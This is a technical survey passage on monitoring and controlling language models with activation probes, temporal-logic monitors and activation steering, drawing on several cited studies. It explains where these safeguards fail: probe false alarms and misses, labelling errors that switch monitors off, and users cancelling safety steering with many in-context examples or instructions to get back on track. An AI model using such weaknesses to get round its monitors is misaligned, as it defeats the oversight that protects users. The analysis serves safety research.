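### Rare harms and false alarms

If the behaviour a probe detects is rare, most of its alarms are usually false, even if the probe is good. Suppose 0.1% of one million conversations are harmful, and the probe misses 5% of those and raises false alarms on 1% of the rest. It then flags 950 harmful conversations and 9,990 harmless ones.

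| | Conversations | Probe fires | Probe does not fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | 9,990 | 989,010 |

The supervisor misses 50 harmful conversations and intervenes needlessly in 9,990 harmless ones. Only 950 of the 10,940 interventions, fewer than one in eleven, are justified. For half the interventions to be justified, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 950/999,000, or about 0.1%, with no increase in misses. This is why Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

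Anthropic pairs the probe with a second classifier that uses more compute. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the second classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. Cunningham and colleagues ran this system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. Steering triggered by this probe alone would therefore have changed about 110 replies for each one the full system would have refused.

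The comparison is a little unfair to the probe, because its developers set a low threshold knowing that a second check would follow. With a higher threshold, the probe would fire less often and miss more. The earlier system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which had no probe, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations.

The second classifier works well partly because its errors differ from the probe's. Cunningham and colleagues found a weaker correlation between the scores of the probe and a fine-tuned classifier than between those of two fine-tuned classifiers. But the arrangement mainly removes false alarms. The second classifier runs only if the probe's score reaches the threshold, so it cannot correct the probe's misses at that threshold.

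### One label for a whole reply

Some of a probe's errors come from its training labels. People can judge whether a reply is harmful much more easily than they can identify the token at which it became harmful, so training data usually have one label per exchange. But the supervisor needs a reading at every token, and the simplest way to train for this is to give each token the label of its exchange.

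Cunningham and colleagues trace the problem to conflicting labels in the training data. If two exchanges share a harmless opening and only one turns into weapons instructions, the same opening appears in the data twice, labelled once as harmful and once as harmless. Because the activations are identical, a probe trained with the standard loss can do no better than give the harmless opening a 50% probability of harm.

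Observability does not require the probe to separate these exchanges during the opening, because they are still the same prefix and the supervisor should allow the same tokens after both. But the labels already differ, so training on them raises the probe's score on innocent text that often precedes harmful text.

The remedy is to weight the tokens. If z_t is the probe's score at token t, averaged over the last 16 tokens, the weight of that token in the training loss is

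exp(z_t / τ) / (sum of exp(z / τ) over all tokens in the exchange)

where τ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on high scores. With τ = 1 and three tokens scoring −3, −3 and 2, the third gets almost 99% of the weight. In a harmful exchange, the probe can therefore give the harmless opening a low score at almost no cost, as long as it gives a high score somewhere. In a harmless exchange, the weight falls on the highest score, which is the likeliest false alarm. Weighting and averaging each reduced the share of successful attacks, and the two together worked best.

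This makes the labels less misleading, but it does not show where the harm begins. Cunningham and colleagues took their labels from a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, so a probe trained on those labels learns to reproduce that classifier's outputs, including its mistakes.

### When a rule depends on many labels

A specification such as "do not reveal the balance until the user has passed the identity check" combines labels from different moments. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* tests a system called TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance), in which a language model supplies such labels and a formal monitor combines them. TRAC uses only text, but the paper's theorem applies equally to labels from a probe.

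TRAC expresses each rule in linear temporal logic and, after every step, rewrites it as the condition that remains to be satisfied. For example, a rule might forbid the model from revealing the balance before the user passes the check. While neither "check passed" nor "balance revealed" is true, the rule stays the same and the verdict is open. If "check passed" becomes true first, the rule becomes "true" and the monitor reports that it is satisfied. If "balance revealed" becomes true first, the rule becomes "false" and the monitor reports a violation.

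The central theorem establishes soundness, assuming a perfect labelling function. If TRAC reports a violation, no continuation could satisfy the rule, and if it reports that the rule is satisfied, no continuation could violate it. In rare cases, TRAC leaves the verdict open even though the outcome is already certain. The theorem guarantees nothing when the labelling function is imperfect. Under the balance rule, for example, if the labeller wrongly marks the check as passed at turn 3, the rule becomes "true" and the monitor stops checking it. If the model then reveals the balance at turn 40, the monitor does not react, even if every label after turn 3 is correct.

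In the experiments, language model agents carried out tasks in three simulated environments while trying to obey rules of this kind. They delivered packages by truck ("package 3 before package 2"), cooked meals in a text game ("if you take an item, examine it in the next step") and did simple science experiments. Six models of different sizes then labelled the individual facts, with these accuracies:

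| Environment | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Truck deliveries | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Cooking | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Science experiments | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Even at an accuracy of 0.98, a long log will probably contain some wrong labels. The experiments used a version of TRAC that restarts a rule after each verdict, to limit the effect of any one wrong label. Restarting does not suit every rule; the balance rule, for example, would then require the user to pass the identity check again.

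TRAC still found violations more accurately than language models that judged the whole log themselves. Even with small labelling models, it had higher F1 scores than the largest judges. The reference verdicts came from the same monitor with perfect labels, so all of TRAC's errors were labelling errors. Giving the judges the correct labels at every step did not reliably help them, which suggests that they had trouble keeping track of the order of events.

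A separate test confirmed this by asking models whether one event eventually followed another in artificial logs. The smaller models began to fail when the events were about 10 steps apart and performed close to chance at longer distances. The strongest models handled this simple rule, but their accuracy also declined with distance on rules with many branches. An automaton avoids this problem because it stores the relevant fact in its state. This is a good reason to use a learned component only for labels and track the sequence of events with a formal monitor.

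TRAC can also intervene. At each step it samples possible continuations and estimates the probability of a violation within the next three steps. If the estimate is too high, it chooses among several new samples, adds a reminder of the rule to the prompt, or takes the next action from a copy of the model instructed only to follow the rules. For every model and environment, at least one of these methods reduced the violation rate without a significant loss in task performance. The interventions did not eliminate violations, and the soundness theorem covers the monitor's verdicts, not the effect of the interventions.

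### Temporal logic over embeddings

TRAC needs a labeller for every fact its rules mention. Robotics researchers have tried to define such facts directly in terms of internal vectors. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lets an engineer specify a fact with example images. A pretrained network turns each image into a vector, called an embedding, and the fact holds when the embedding of the current camera image is within a distance ε of the nearest example's embedding. The logic then combines these facts using the operators "always", "eventually" and "until".

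In one example, the rule is that a robot's gripper must never hold an object, and the example images show an empty gripper. Over four frames, the distances to the nearest example are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The threshold ε is 0.409, so the monitor reports a violation at the fourth frame, when the gripper has in fact grasped the object. The same method would work with a language model's activations and example texts, but like a probe, it would depend on a well-chosen threshold. Kapoor and colleagues call a monitor semantically correct if its output always matches the true state of the world, and they estimate this agreement by experiment.

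They choose ε with conformal prediction, a statistical method that can also set a probe's threshold. Suppose a developer collects 99 harmful replies, records the probe's highest score on each, and sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest of these scores. A new harmful reply is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the chance that it scores below the threshold is 5%. This probabilistic guarantee requires no assumptions about how the probe works.

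*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) extends such guarantees to rules about the past, such as "the car has kept a safe distance for the last K steps". One of its monitors estimates the current distance at each step and stores the estimates. The other estimates the smallest distance over the whole period directly from recent images. The paper proves that, within a natural class of methods, one number per temporal condition is the least information that suffices to check every "and" and "or" combination of the conditions. In a simulation of pedestrians at a crossroads, storing the estimates gave tighter guarantees over short periods. Over long periods, the direct estimate gave guarantees up to four times tighter, because a guarantee based on stored estimates must allow for an error at any of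 the steps.

All these guarantees assume that the new cases and the calibration cases were, in effect, drawn from the same pool in random order. Steering alone can break this assumption, because it changes the text that the probe reads next. The choice of pool also matters. If the developer calibrates on all conversations, of which only 0.1% are harmful, the probe can miss every harmful one and still meet a guarantee that 95% of its readings are correct. This is why the 99 replies in the example had to be harmful, and the 5% applies only to future harmful replies of the same kind.

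## Whether steering can prevent a forbidden behaviour

If the probe is always right and always fires in time, the supervisor's success depends on steering, its only means of acting on the model. In supervisory control theory, an event that the supervisor disables cannot happen next. Steering by adding a vector to the activations has a weaker effect, and sometimes a different one.

### Lowering a probability

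Suppose a forbidden token has a probability of 0.20, and steering lowers its logit by 4 relative to all the others. The odds of the token were 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. Softmax multiplies them by e⁻⁴, or about 0.018, so the probability falls to about 0.0046. This is a large reduction, but a reply may give the token many chances to appear. With 500 independent chances, the probability that it appears at least once is

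1 − (1 − 0.0046)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

In a real reply the chances are neither equal nor independent, which changes the figure but does not make it zero. Steering would have to lower the logit by about 9.4 to reduce the figure to 1%, and by another 2.3 for each further tenfold reduction, whereas masking makes it exactly zero.

Pushing harder does not close the gap. Most current models rescale the final vector to a standard size before computing the logits. This limits how far apart the logits can be, so every token keeps some minimum probability however strong the steering is. (Computers round extremely small probabilities to zero, but only when the logits differ by about 100.)

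In the theory's notation, S(x) therefore still contains every token, so the supervised language is the same as the unsupervised one. Probabilistic versions of the theory do not help either. Gu and Zhu mention two in their review of related work, and in both a disabled event never happens. One rescales the probabilities of the enabled events, as a mask does. The other treats a disabled event as an attempt that leaves the state unchanged, like a refused tool call.

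Steering can even make a forbidden output more likely. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed a simplified model in which steering at strength α adds αmᵢ to the logit of token i. The slope mᵢ is large if the token is much more probable in the texts that show the wanted trait than in those that lack it. From softmax it follows that

rate of change of log pᵢ = mᵢ − average slope

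where the average weights each token by its current probability. As α grows, the average rises towards the largest slope. A token with an intermediate slope therefore becomes more probable at first and less probable later.

Suppose a developer steers a medical assistant towards caution. It can answer directly (slope 0), tell the patient to stop taking a medicine (slope 1) or refer the patient to a doctor (slope 2). Telling the patient to stop the medicine is forbidden.

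| Strength α | Direct answer | "Stop taking it" | "Ask your doctor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 64% | 9.7% | 26% |
| 2 | 23% | 9.2% | 68% |
| 4 | 0.6% | 1.8% | 98% |

At a strength of 2, the assistant is much more cautious on average, but the forbidden answer is almost twice as likely as without steering. Taimeskhanov and colleagues assume that each context expresses a single concept and that the model has learned its training data perfectly. Neither assumption is realistic, but they also observed the rise and fall in token probability in real language models. The strength at which a token's probability peaks depends on the context, so a strength that suppresses a token after one prompt may promote it after another.

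### When the sampler discards unlikely tokens

If the program always takes the most probable token, steering only has to put some other token ahead of the forbidden one. Suppose the forbidden token has a probability of 0.60 and the runner-up 0.20. Their logits differ by ln 3, or about 1.1, so steering that lowers the forbidden token's logit by 4 prevents the program from choosing it. If the probabilities are 0.999 and 0.0005, the logits differ by 7.6 and the same steering fails. To guarantee that steering works in every run, the designer would need to know that it exceeds the difference in logits for every prefix.

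The effect of steering is less predictable when the sampler discards unlikely tokens. A common rule keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to 95%. After steering, the forbidden token has a probability of 0.0046, so the sampler discards it if more probable tokens already reach that total. But if a thousand other tokens share the rest of the probability about equally, each has roughly 0.001, and the sampler keeps the forbidden token because it is the most probable.

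A program that checks before each draw whether a forbidden token can still be sampled must know which token is forbidden, so it could simply mask that token. Steering is useful mainly for behaviours that no list of tokens describes, and for those behaviours the choice of sampler does little to determine whether steering can prevent them.

### Refusal as a forced event

Developers usually use steering to make a model refuse, and seldom to suppress a particular token. Making a model refuse is closer to forcing an event than to disabling one. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (Reniers and Cai, 2024) extends the classical theory to supervisors that can force events as well as disable them. A forced event happens immediately and pre-empts all others, even uncontrollable ones. An event can be forcible without being controllable. For instance, air traffic control can order a plane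 to land now but cannot keep it in the air forever.

Their condition is called forcible-controllability. After every string x in K, at least one of the following must hold (K again includes all its prefixes):

- Every uncontrollable event that can follow x keeps the plant in K.
- Some forcible event keeps the plant in K, and K contains no continuation of x by an event that is not forcible.

The second option excludes other continuations because forcing pre-empts them, and the supervisor is supposed to achieve K exactly.

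In the private-data example, the supervisor had to forbid the assistant from starting a message after private data arrived, because it could not prevent the leak that might follow. Suppose we add a forcible event c, "the program cancels the message", which can follow *us*. The specification can now include *us* and *usc* and exclude only *usl*. The supervisor lets the assistant start the message and then forces the cancellation, which works only if the cancellation always comes before the leak. Developers hope that a trigger that fires mid-reply will likewise let the supervisor step in before any harm occurs.

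Reniers and Cai prove that a nonblocking supervisor can achieve a nonempty specification exactly when the specification is forcibly-controllable. When the supervisor observes every event, any specification has a largest forcibly-controllable part. However, the supervisor that achieves this part may list several events it could force, and in practice it can force only one at a time. If it must commit to one, there is generally no maximally permissive choice.

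Rules based on forcing can also conflict. Suppose one rule forces a refusal when a request is harmful, and another forces a handover to a human. Either rule works alone, but each excludes the other's response. A supervisor that had to satisfy both could therefore force neither event, and the harmful reply would go ahead.

A program that stops the model and prints a fixed refusal forces an event in this strict sense. Steering only makes a refusal likely, and in the CAST tests several models still answered some harmful prompts under constant steering. A refusal also takes many tokens, so a model that begins with "I can't help with that" can still go on to help.

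### Forcing on an ambiguous reading

Forcing becomes harder when the supervisor cannot tell which situation it is in. Tong and Cai study supervisors that can force events but not disable them, and that observe only some events. They first define forcibility, the condition for full observation. After each string in K, either K permits everything that can happen, or it permits only forcible events, and at least one of them. For partial observation they need a stronger condition, forcing consistency. For each observation, there must be a single set E of forcible events that works for every string x in K with that observation:

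- If any event in E can follow x, then K permits exactly those events in E that can follow x.
- If none can, then K permits everything that can follow x.

Tong and Cai prove that a supervisor of this kind can achieve a nonempty K if and only if K is forcing consistent.

The two drafts from the discussion of probes show why forcing consistency is stronger than forcibility. Draft A reveals a colleague's salary, draft B quotes a public job advertisement, and the trigger fires on both. The supervisor can replace either draft with a refusal. The specification requires a refusal for A and permits either sending or refusing for B. The specification is forcible, because the supervisor could treat each draft correctly if it could distinguish them. It is not forcing consistent. If E contains the refusal, the supervisor also replaces draft B, which rules out sending it even though the specification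 permits that. If E is empty, draft A is sent. False alarms are more restrictive when the supervisor forces events than when it disables them, because forcing an event removes every other option after each lookalike string, while disabling an event removes only that one.

There may also be no best supervisor. In an example adapted from Tong and Cai, an assistant opens either a public or a confidential file and then either posts to a forum or stops. The only forbidden sequence is posting after opening the confidential file. The supervisor can force the assistant to open a particular file or to stop, but if it leaves the choice of file open, it does not observe which one the assistant opened. It has two safe options:

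- Force the public file, then let the assistant post or stop.
- Allow either file, then force the assistant to stop.

The first permits posting but not the confidential file, and the second permits the confidential file but not posting. A supervisor that allowed everything the two allow between them would have to force a stop after one file and not after the other, without knowing which was open. (Tong and Cai's own second supervisor also forces the confidential file, which safety does not require.)

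Normality and relative observability can restore a unique answer for disabling, but Tong and Cai leave a comparable condition for forcing to future work. A developer who uses triggered refusals therefore has to decide which harmless behaviour to give up, and there is not yet a standard way in the theory to choose.

### States that no prompt produces

A disabling supervisor only removes possibilities, so the supervised plant can do only what the original plant could have done. Masking has this property because it acts after the model has computed its activations, so the activations at any prefix are the same as without the mask.

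Steering changes the model's activations directly. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that a prompt can almost never produce the same activations as steering. There are only countably many prompts, so they can produce only countably many points in a continuous activation space, and a steered activation almost certainly matches none of them. The proof adapts the one for injectivity by replacing one of the two unsteered activations with a steered one.

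The result covers vectors computed as the difference between two average activations, provided each average includes at least two texts. With only one text on each side, adding the difference to the second text's activation could give a result exactly equal to the first's. If someone builds a vector to match a prompt at one token, the match almost surely fails at the next token.

Mishra and colleagues also searched for prompts that would reproduce the steered activations in three models of about 1 billion parameters or less, using vectors that suppress refusal or add an "evil" persona. The algorithm that recovers prompts from ordinary activations failed on the steered ones at the first token. Choosing the nearest token at each position instead mostly returned the original prompt, which produced the unsteered reply when run. They also tried to imitate the steering by putting up to 64 examples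 of harmful questions and answers in the prompt. With 32 or more, Llama 3.2 1B often stopped refusing, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples.

The theorem concerns exact matches in exact arithmetic. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close a prompt can come, and a near match might behave the same way. Even so, the result means that a designer must include a record of the steering, as well as the text, in the plant's state. The prefix fully describes the state of an unsteered model, but if one of two runs with identical text was steered 50 tokens ago, their next-token probabilities can differ because attention still draws on the changed activations. The simple plant with two states still gives the right set of possible texts, but any claim about probabilities needs the larger state.

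Steering can expose weaknesses that tests with prompts alone miss. Mishra and colleagues showed this with a version of Llama 3 8B trained to resist changes to its activations. Making the reply begin with "Here" never produced a harmful answer, but steering did on 91% of the 572 prompts. A developer who adds steering for safety should therefore test the steered model, since good results without steering are weak evidence about states that only steering can reach. The probe should also be tested on the steered model, because its training activations usually come from an unsteered one.

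### Recovering while still steered

A latched trigger keeps steering until the reply ends, but the model may stop following the steering before then. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday subjects while steering them towards something unrelated. In one case, they asked Llama 3.3 70B to explain how to calculate a probability while steering it with a vector for body positions. It began to write about standing, sitting and lying, but then, with the steering still on, it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation of probability.

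This model restarted explicitly in 7.4% of about 4,900 steered replies, and in 3.8% the new attempt was better than the first. For the other four models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, the new attempt was better in less than 1% of steered replies. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 trials.

One control that helps explain the recoveries comes from McKenzie and colleagues, who gave an unsteered copy of the model the off-topic openings and let it continue. The unsteered copy restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% for the steered model in the matched comparison. About 95% of the unsteered copy's corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% of the steered model's. Reading its own off-topic text is therefore enough to make the model restart, so it does not need to detect the steering.

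The second control tested whether the new on-topic text was enough to keep the model on topic. The table gives the average relevance, from 0 to 100, of what the steered model wrote next.

| Text before the continuation | Relevance |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7 |
| On-topic text of the same length, from an unsteered model | 30.4 |
| The model's own correction | 54.5 |

On-topic text accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest may come from the wording of the correction or from something inside the model. Zeroing 26 internal features associated with self-correction lowered the rate of successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%, while zeroing random features did not lower it.

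The most worrying result for a supervisor is that successful recoveries rose from 3.8% to 14.8% when McKenzie and colleagues added a prompt instruction to stop and get back on track after going off-topic. Users can write such instructions too. The experiments did not test safety steering, so the rates may differ for refusals. They also counted only explicit restarts and so missed any silent recovery. But they show that a steered model can return to what the steering was pushing it away from, which a forced event in the strict sense would have pre-empted.

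### How many directions a refusal needs

Adding one vector can work well only if one direction captures the behaviour. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested this in October 2026 on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. They looked for the smallest number of directions that could both induce refusal when added and suppress it when removed, and beyond which more directions would bring little improvement.

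Steering along one direction was enough for refusals that come from safety training. This is encouraging for triggers like CAST's, which try to induce this kind of refusal. Several directions worked about equally well, so the one a developer finds may not be the only one involved.

Removing the safety direction had little effect when an instruction told the model to refuse every request. Wang and colleagues then built new directions from pairs of refusing and cooperative answers to harmless questions. Removing even five of these did not reliably stop refusals on Llama, and on Qwen it did so only by making many answers incoherent.

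Removing a direction seems closer to disabling an event than adding a vector does. The program subtracts the activation's component along the direction, so a probe that reads this direction immediately afterwards gets exactly zero on every run. Yet the model could still refuse, so a zero reading did not guarantee that the behaviour was absent from the text, even though refusal is one of the most studied behaviours. Wang and colleagues tested only refusal and only two fairly small models, so it remains unknown how many directions are involved in other behaviours, such as leaking private data.

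### When the context outweighs the steering

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a formula for how steering and the prompt combine. They treat the model as if it held a degree of belief in a concept, such as "I am answering as a psychopath". Examples in the prompt act as evidence for the concept, and steering changes the prior belief, the one before any evidence. On this account,

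log-odds of the behaviour = aα + b + γNᶜ

where α is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and a, b, γ and c are constants fitted to the model's behaviour. The exponent c is less than 1, so each new example counts for less than the one before.

The two terms are added together, so enough examples can cancel any fixed amount of steering. Suppose a = 1, b = −8, γ = 2 and c = ½. Without steering, the behaviour becomes more likely than not after 16 examples. Steering against it with α = −4 raises this number to 36, and α = −8 raises it to 64. With α = −4, the probability of the behaviour rises fairly abruptly, from 12% after 25 examples to 88% after 49, so tests that used only short prompts would miss the failure.

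Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, with five undesirable personas and up to 128 examples. For steering strengths left out of the fit, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's average behaviour. The formula also predicted the crossover points well. It stops working when the steering is very strong, and on at least one other model steering had no clear effect. The test questions had yes-or-no answers, which are much simpler than a long reply. A developer could raise the steering strength as the conversation grows, but the strength would eventually leave the range where the formula holds, and strong steering also harms ordinary answers.

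Mishra and colleagues object that steering and examples are not equivalent, because examples cannot reproduce the steered activations. They are right about the activations, but the formula predicts only how often each answer occurs, and two different internal states can give the same odds. The result about outputs is more serious for a supervisor, because a user can undo the effect of steering with examples alone.

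### Why reachability is a different question

Much work on "controlling" language models is about whether some input can bring the model to a desired output, a property called reachability. Showing that a model can reach a desired output does not show that a supervisor can keep it away from a forbidden one. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful treatment of reachability. It treats a dialogue as a system with inputs and measures a property of each reply, such as formality on a scale from 0 to 1. The reachable set from an opening contains every value that some sequence of inputs can produce after a given number of turns. *GenCtrl* calls the model controllable on a set of values if it can reach that set from every opening.

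Supervisory controllability instead requires that *no* uncontrollable event can take the plant out of the specification. A model that is more controllable by GenCtrl's definition can be harder to supervise. If prompts can bring a model to any level of formality, it is fully controllable by that definition, but a user can also bring it to a level that the operator has forbidden. A model that ignored its prompts and always wrote the same harmless sentence would have a tiny reachable set but be trivial to supervise.

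GenCtrl estimates reachable sets by sampling. Divide the possible measurements into n categories and choose a small probability p and an error rate δ. If the number of independent samples is at least

max(n, log(δ/n) / log(1 − p))

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the samples include every category whose probability is p or more. With two categories, "safe" and "unsafe", p = 1% and δ = 5%, this takes 368 samples. If none of them is unsafe, the developer can be 95% confident that unsafe replies have a probability below 1%. For one in a million, it takes about 3.7 million samples. The method needs no knowledge of how the model works, so it could also evaluate a steered one. But it treats outcomes rarer than p as negligible, whereas a supervisor in the classical sense has to exclude them too.

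The experiments concern prompting. Three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters wrote stories at a requested level of formality, and a message after each attempt reported the level they had achieved. None could reach the whole range of formality within five turns from at least 90% of the openings. With five examples in the first prompt, Qwen 3 4B and Gemma 3 4B could, but SmolLM3 3B still could not. Even when the models could reach a level, they did not always produce it on request, and they often overshot after feedback. In a one-turn test without examples, even a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random guessing.

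Cheng and colleagues point out that these results hold only for the chosen inputs, openings and measurement. A bound based on ordinary users' inputs therefore does not cover an attacker's.

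## Guarantees proved about activations

Steering can set an activation exactly, because the program overwrites the values the model computed. Several methods therefore come with theorems about where the activation ends up. Steering still cannot make a sentence impossible, and what the theorems imply about the generated text depends on further assumptions, which differ between methods.

### The smallest push that satisfies a probe

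In CAST the probe decides whether to steer, and the developer fixes the strength in advance. Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, let the probe decide both. They look for the smallest vector θ that brings the probe's score down to an allowed maximum c:

minimise |θ|² subject to w·(h + θ) ≤ c

Any θ is the sum of a part parallel to w and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part makes θ longer without changing the score, so the smallest θ has none and must be a multiple of w. If the score is already at or below c, the answer is zero. Otherwise the shortest push stops exactly at the boundary, where w·(h + θ) = c, which gives

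θ = ((c − w·h) / |w|²) w

In the earlier example, h = (2, −1, 0.5) and w = (1, 0, 2), so the score is 3 and |w|² is 5. With c = 2, the push is −w/5 = (−0.2, 0, −0.4), and the new activation (1.8, −1, 0.1) scores 2. This push has length 0.45, while steering along v = (−1, 1, 0) to the same score would take a push of length 1.41.

If the probe reports a probability, the program first converts the maximum allowed probability, p, into a score, ln(p/(1 − p)). The same formula with a minimum instead of a maximum strengthens a property that is too weak.

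The smallest push may not be the most effective, because it follows the probe's vector, which Sadeghi and Becker found was not the best direction for steering.

Cheng and Amo Alonso first try to choose the pushes at all layers together so that their total size is as small as possible. This is hard because the layers are nonlinear, so they solve the problem for each layer separately. The total may then be larger than necessary, but the activation after steering is still guaranteed to satisfy the layer's probe at every controlled layer and every generated token, whatever the user typed and whichever tokens the program drew. This guarantee needs no assumption about what the probe has learned.

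The tests steered Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B on toxicity, negative sentiment and the choice between English and Spanish. After steering, the probes' readings fell in the requested range in every case. The formula guarantees this mathematically, so the tests mainly check whether the code implements it correctly.

### What would carry the guarantee to the text

A lemma in the same paper gives a sufficient condition for the guarantee to reach the text. Let a(h) be the score that the finished output would get if the rest of the model continued from activation h. The condition is

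probe(h) = a(h) for every possible activation h

If it holds, keeping the probe's reading in a range also keeps the output's score in that range. Cheng and Amo Alonso say the assumptions behind this rarely hold in practice, and there are good reasons to agree. The probe is a weighted sum followed by a simple curve, whereas a(h) includes all the remaining layers. "Every possible activation" also includes steered ones, which ordinary prompts almost never produce, so the probe's training data contain no examples of the activations the guarantee relies on. Finally, a single activation does not determine a sampled reply.

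In the experiments, steering the activations also affected the generated text. Lowering the allowed maximum steadily reduced the share of toxic and negative continuations, but some remained even at the strictest setting. On held-out data, the probes were about 90% accurate for toxicity, 80% for sentiment and nearly 100% for language. Steering also changed language more completely than toxicity or sentiment.

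The language test's errors were largest on unfamiliar text. The table gives the average probability that the steered output was Spanish, as estimated by a separate classifier.

| Prompts | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Poems | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Computer code | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.93 |

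Gemma often answered in French or Portuguese instead. Training a probe only on English and Spanish does not ensure that French falls on the English side of its boundary, so the activations could satisfy the constraint while the text was in the wrong language.

Cheng and Amo Alonso also noticed that LiSeCo worked less well when the prompt already had the unwanted property, and they recommend using it for prevention rather than correction. This fits the result of the backtracking experiment.

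### Steering only after a measured gain

MERA (Mechanistic Error Reduction with Abstention) uses the same projection to reduce a model's errors. In *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025) train a linear probe to predict the model's error on a question, defined as one minus the probability the model gives to the correct answer. When the predicted error exceeds a threshold c, MERA shifts the activation to bring the predicted error down to c.

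The paper prints this rule twice, and the two versions disagree. The first is the LiSeCo formula, which steers when w·h > c. The second gives the strength as

λ = max(0, (c − w·h) / |w|²)

When the predicted error is too high, c − w·h is negative, so this λ is zero and the program doesn't steer. When the predicted error is already below c, λ is positive and steering raises the error to c. With c = 2 and |w|² = 5, a score of 3 should give λ = −0.2 but gives 0, and a score of 1 should give 0 but gives +0.2. Replacing "max" with "min" fixes the formula. The surrounding text describes the correct rule, so this is probably a misprint, but a developer who copied the second formula would get a program that steers only when it shouldn't.

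The main contribution is the choice of c. The developer tries K candidate thresholds on N labelled questions that played no part in training the probe, and measures how much each one changes the model's accuracy. MERA accepts a threshold only if the measured gain exceeds

b = √( ln(2K/δ) / (2N) )

and picks the best of those it accepts. If none qualifies, it never steers on that task.

The bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For N independent measurements between 0 and 1, the average differs from its expected value by more than b with probability at most 2·exp(−2Nb²). The chance that this happens for at least one of K thresholds is at most K times as large. Setting 2K·exp(−2Nb²) equal to δ and solving for b gives the formula. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold that passes has a real gain on new questions of the same kind.

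Steering can turn a wrong answer into a right one (+1) or a right answer into a wrong one (−1), so the change in accuracy on one question ranges from −1 to 1. The proof assumes a range of 0 to 1, and allowing for the wider range doubles b.

| Calibration questions | Gain required by the formula | Gain required with the wider range |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 12.3 points | 24.7 points |
| 1,000 | 6.2 points | 12.3 points |
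| 10,000 | 1.9 points | 3.9 points |

Hedström and colleagues had only 210 to 250 calibration questions per task, so with K = 10 and δ = 0.01, their formula required a threshold to gain 12 to 13 points before MERA would use it.

The experiments covered six small models on five tasks, with two ways of reading the answer. Accuracy improved in 24 of the 60 combinations, stayed the same in 34 and fell very slightly in 2. A second set of results, reported as raw differences, includes losses of up to 4 points. These losses are hard to reconcile with a rule that requires a 12-point gain before steering.

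Some of the gains are less impressive than they look. On a spam-detection task, steering raised one Qwen 2.5 3B model's score from 10.8% to about 89%. Several other models also scored exactly 10.8% without steering, which suggests that they gave the rarer answer to every message. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 89.2%.

MERA's guarantee concerns the accuracy of the model's answers rather than its activations. The calibration measures accuracy directly, so it would work equally well with a poor probe or any other steering method. However, the guarantee covers only average accuracy. A threshold that raises accuracy by 15 percentage points may correct 20 of every 100 answers and make 5 correct ones wrong. This is not enough for a supervisor that must prevent a particular harm, because its successes do not make up for its failures.

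### Barriers with curved boundaries

A single linear boundary describes safe activations only crudely. SaP, an earlier method, learns several linear constraints and uses gradient descent to search for a nearby activation that satisfies them all. It must consider the constraints together because a change that satisfies one can violate another. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) introduces BarrierSteer, which replaces the linear constraints with small neural networks that can represent curved boundaries, and replaces the search with a formula.

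It borrows the control barrier function, a tool for keeping robots and other moving systems out of danger. A function b is positive in the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. The controller must ensure that

rate of change of b ≥ −αb

Suppose b is a car's distance from a wall in metres, and α is 0.5 per second. At 10 metres, the car may approach at up to 5 metres per second, and at 2 metres the limit drops to 1 metre per second. At the wall, b is zero, so the car may not move forward. If the state is already outside the safe region, b is negative and the condition requires the state to move back towards it. Like controllability, the condition is meant to ensure that intervention happens while it can still help.

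For a language model, let hₜ be the activation at the current token and hₜ₋₁ the one before. The model's own movement is hₜ − hₜ₋₁. When some b is negative, the program looks for the closest movement u that satisfies the barrier condition:

minimise |u − (hₜ − hₜ₋₁)|² subject to ∇b(hₜ)·u + αb(hₜ) ≥ 0

Here ∇b is the gradient of b, the direction in which b rises fastest. This is a quadratic program, meaning that it minimises a squared distance under linear constraints, and it has an exact solution when there are one or two constraints. The program then replaces hₜ with hₜ₋₁ + u.

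To combine K barriers into one, Tran and colleagues use

B = −(1/κ) ln(exp(−κb₁) + … + exp(−κb_K))

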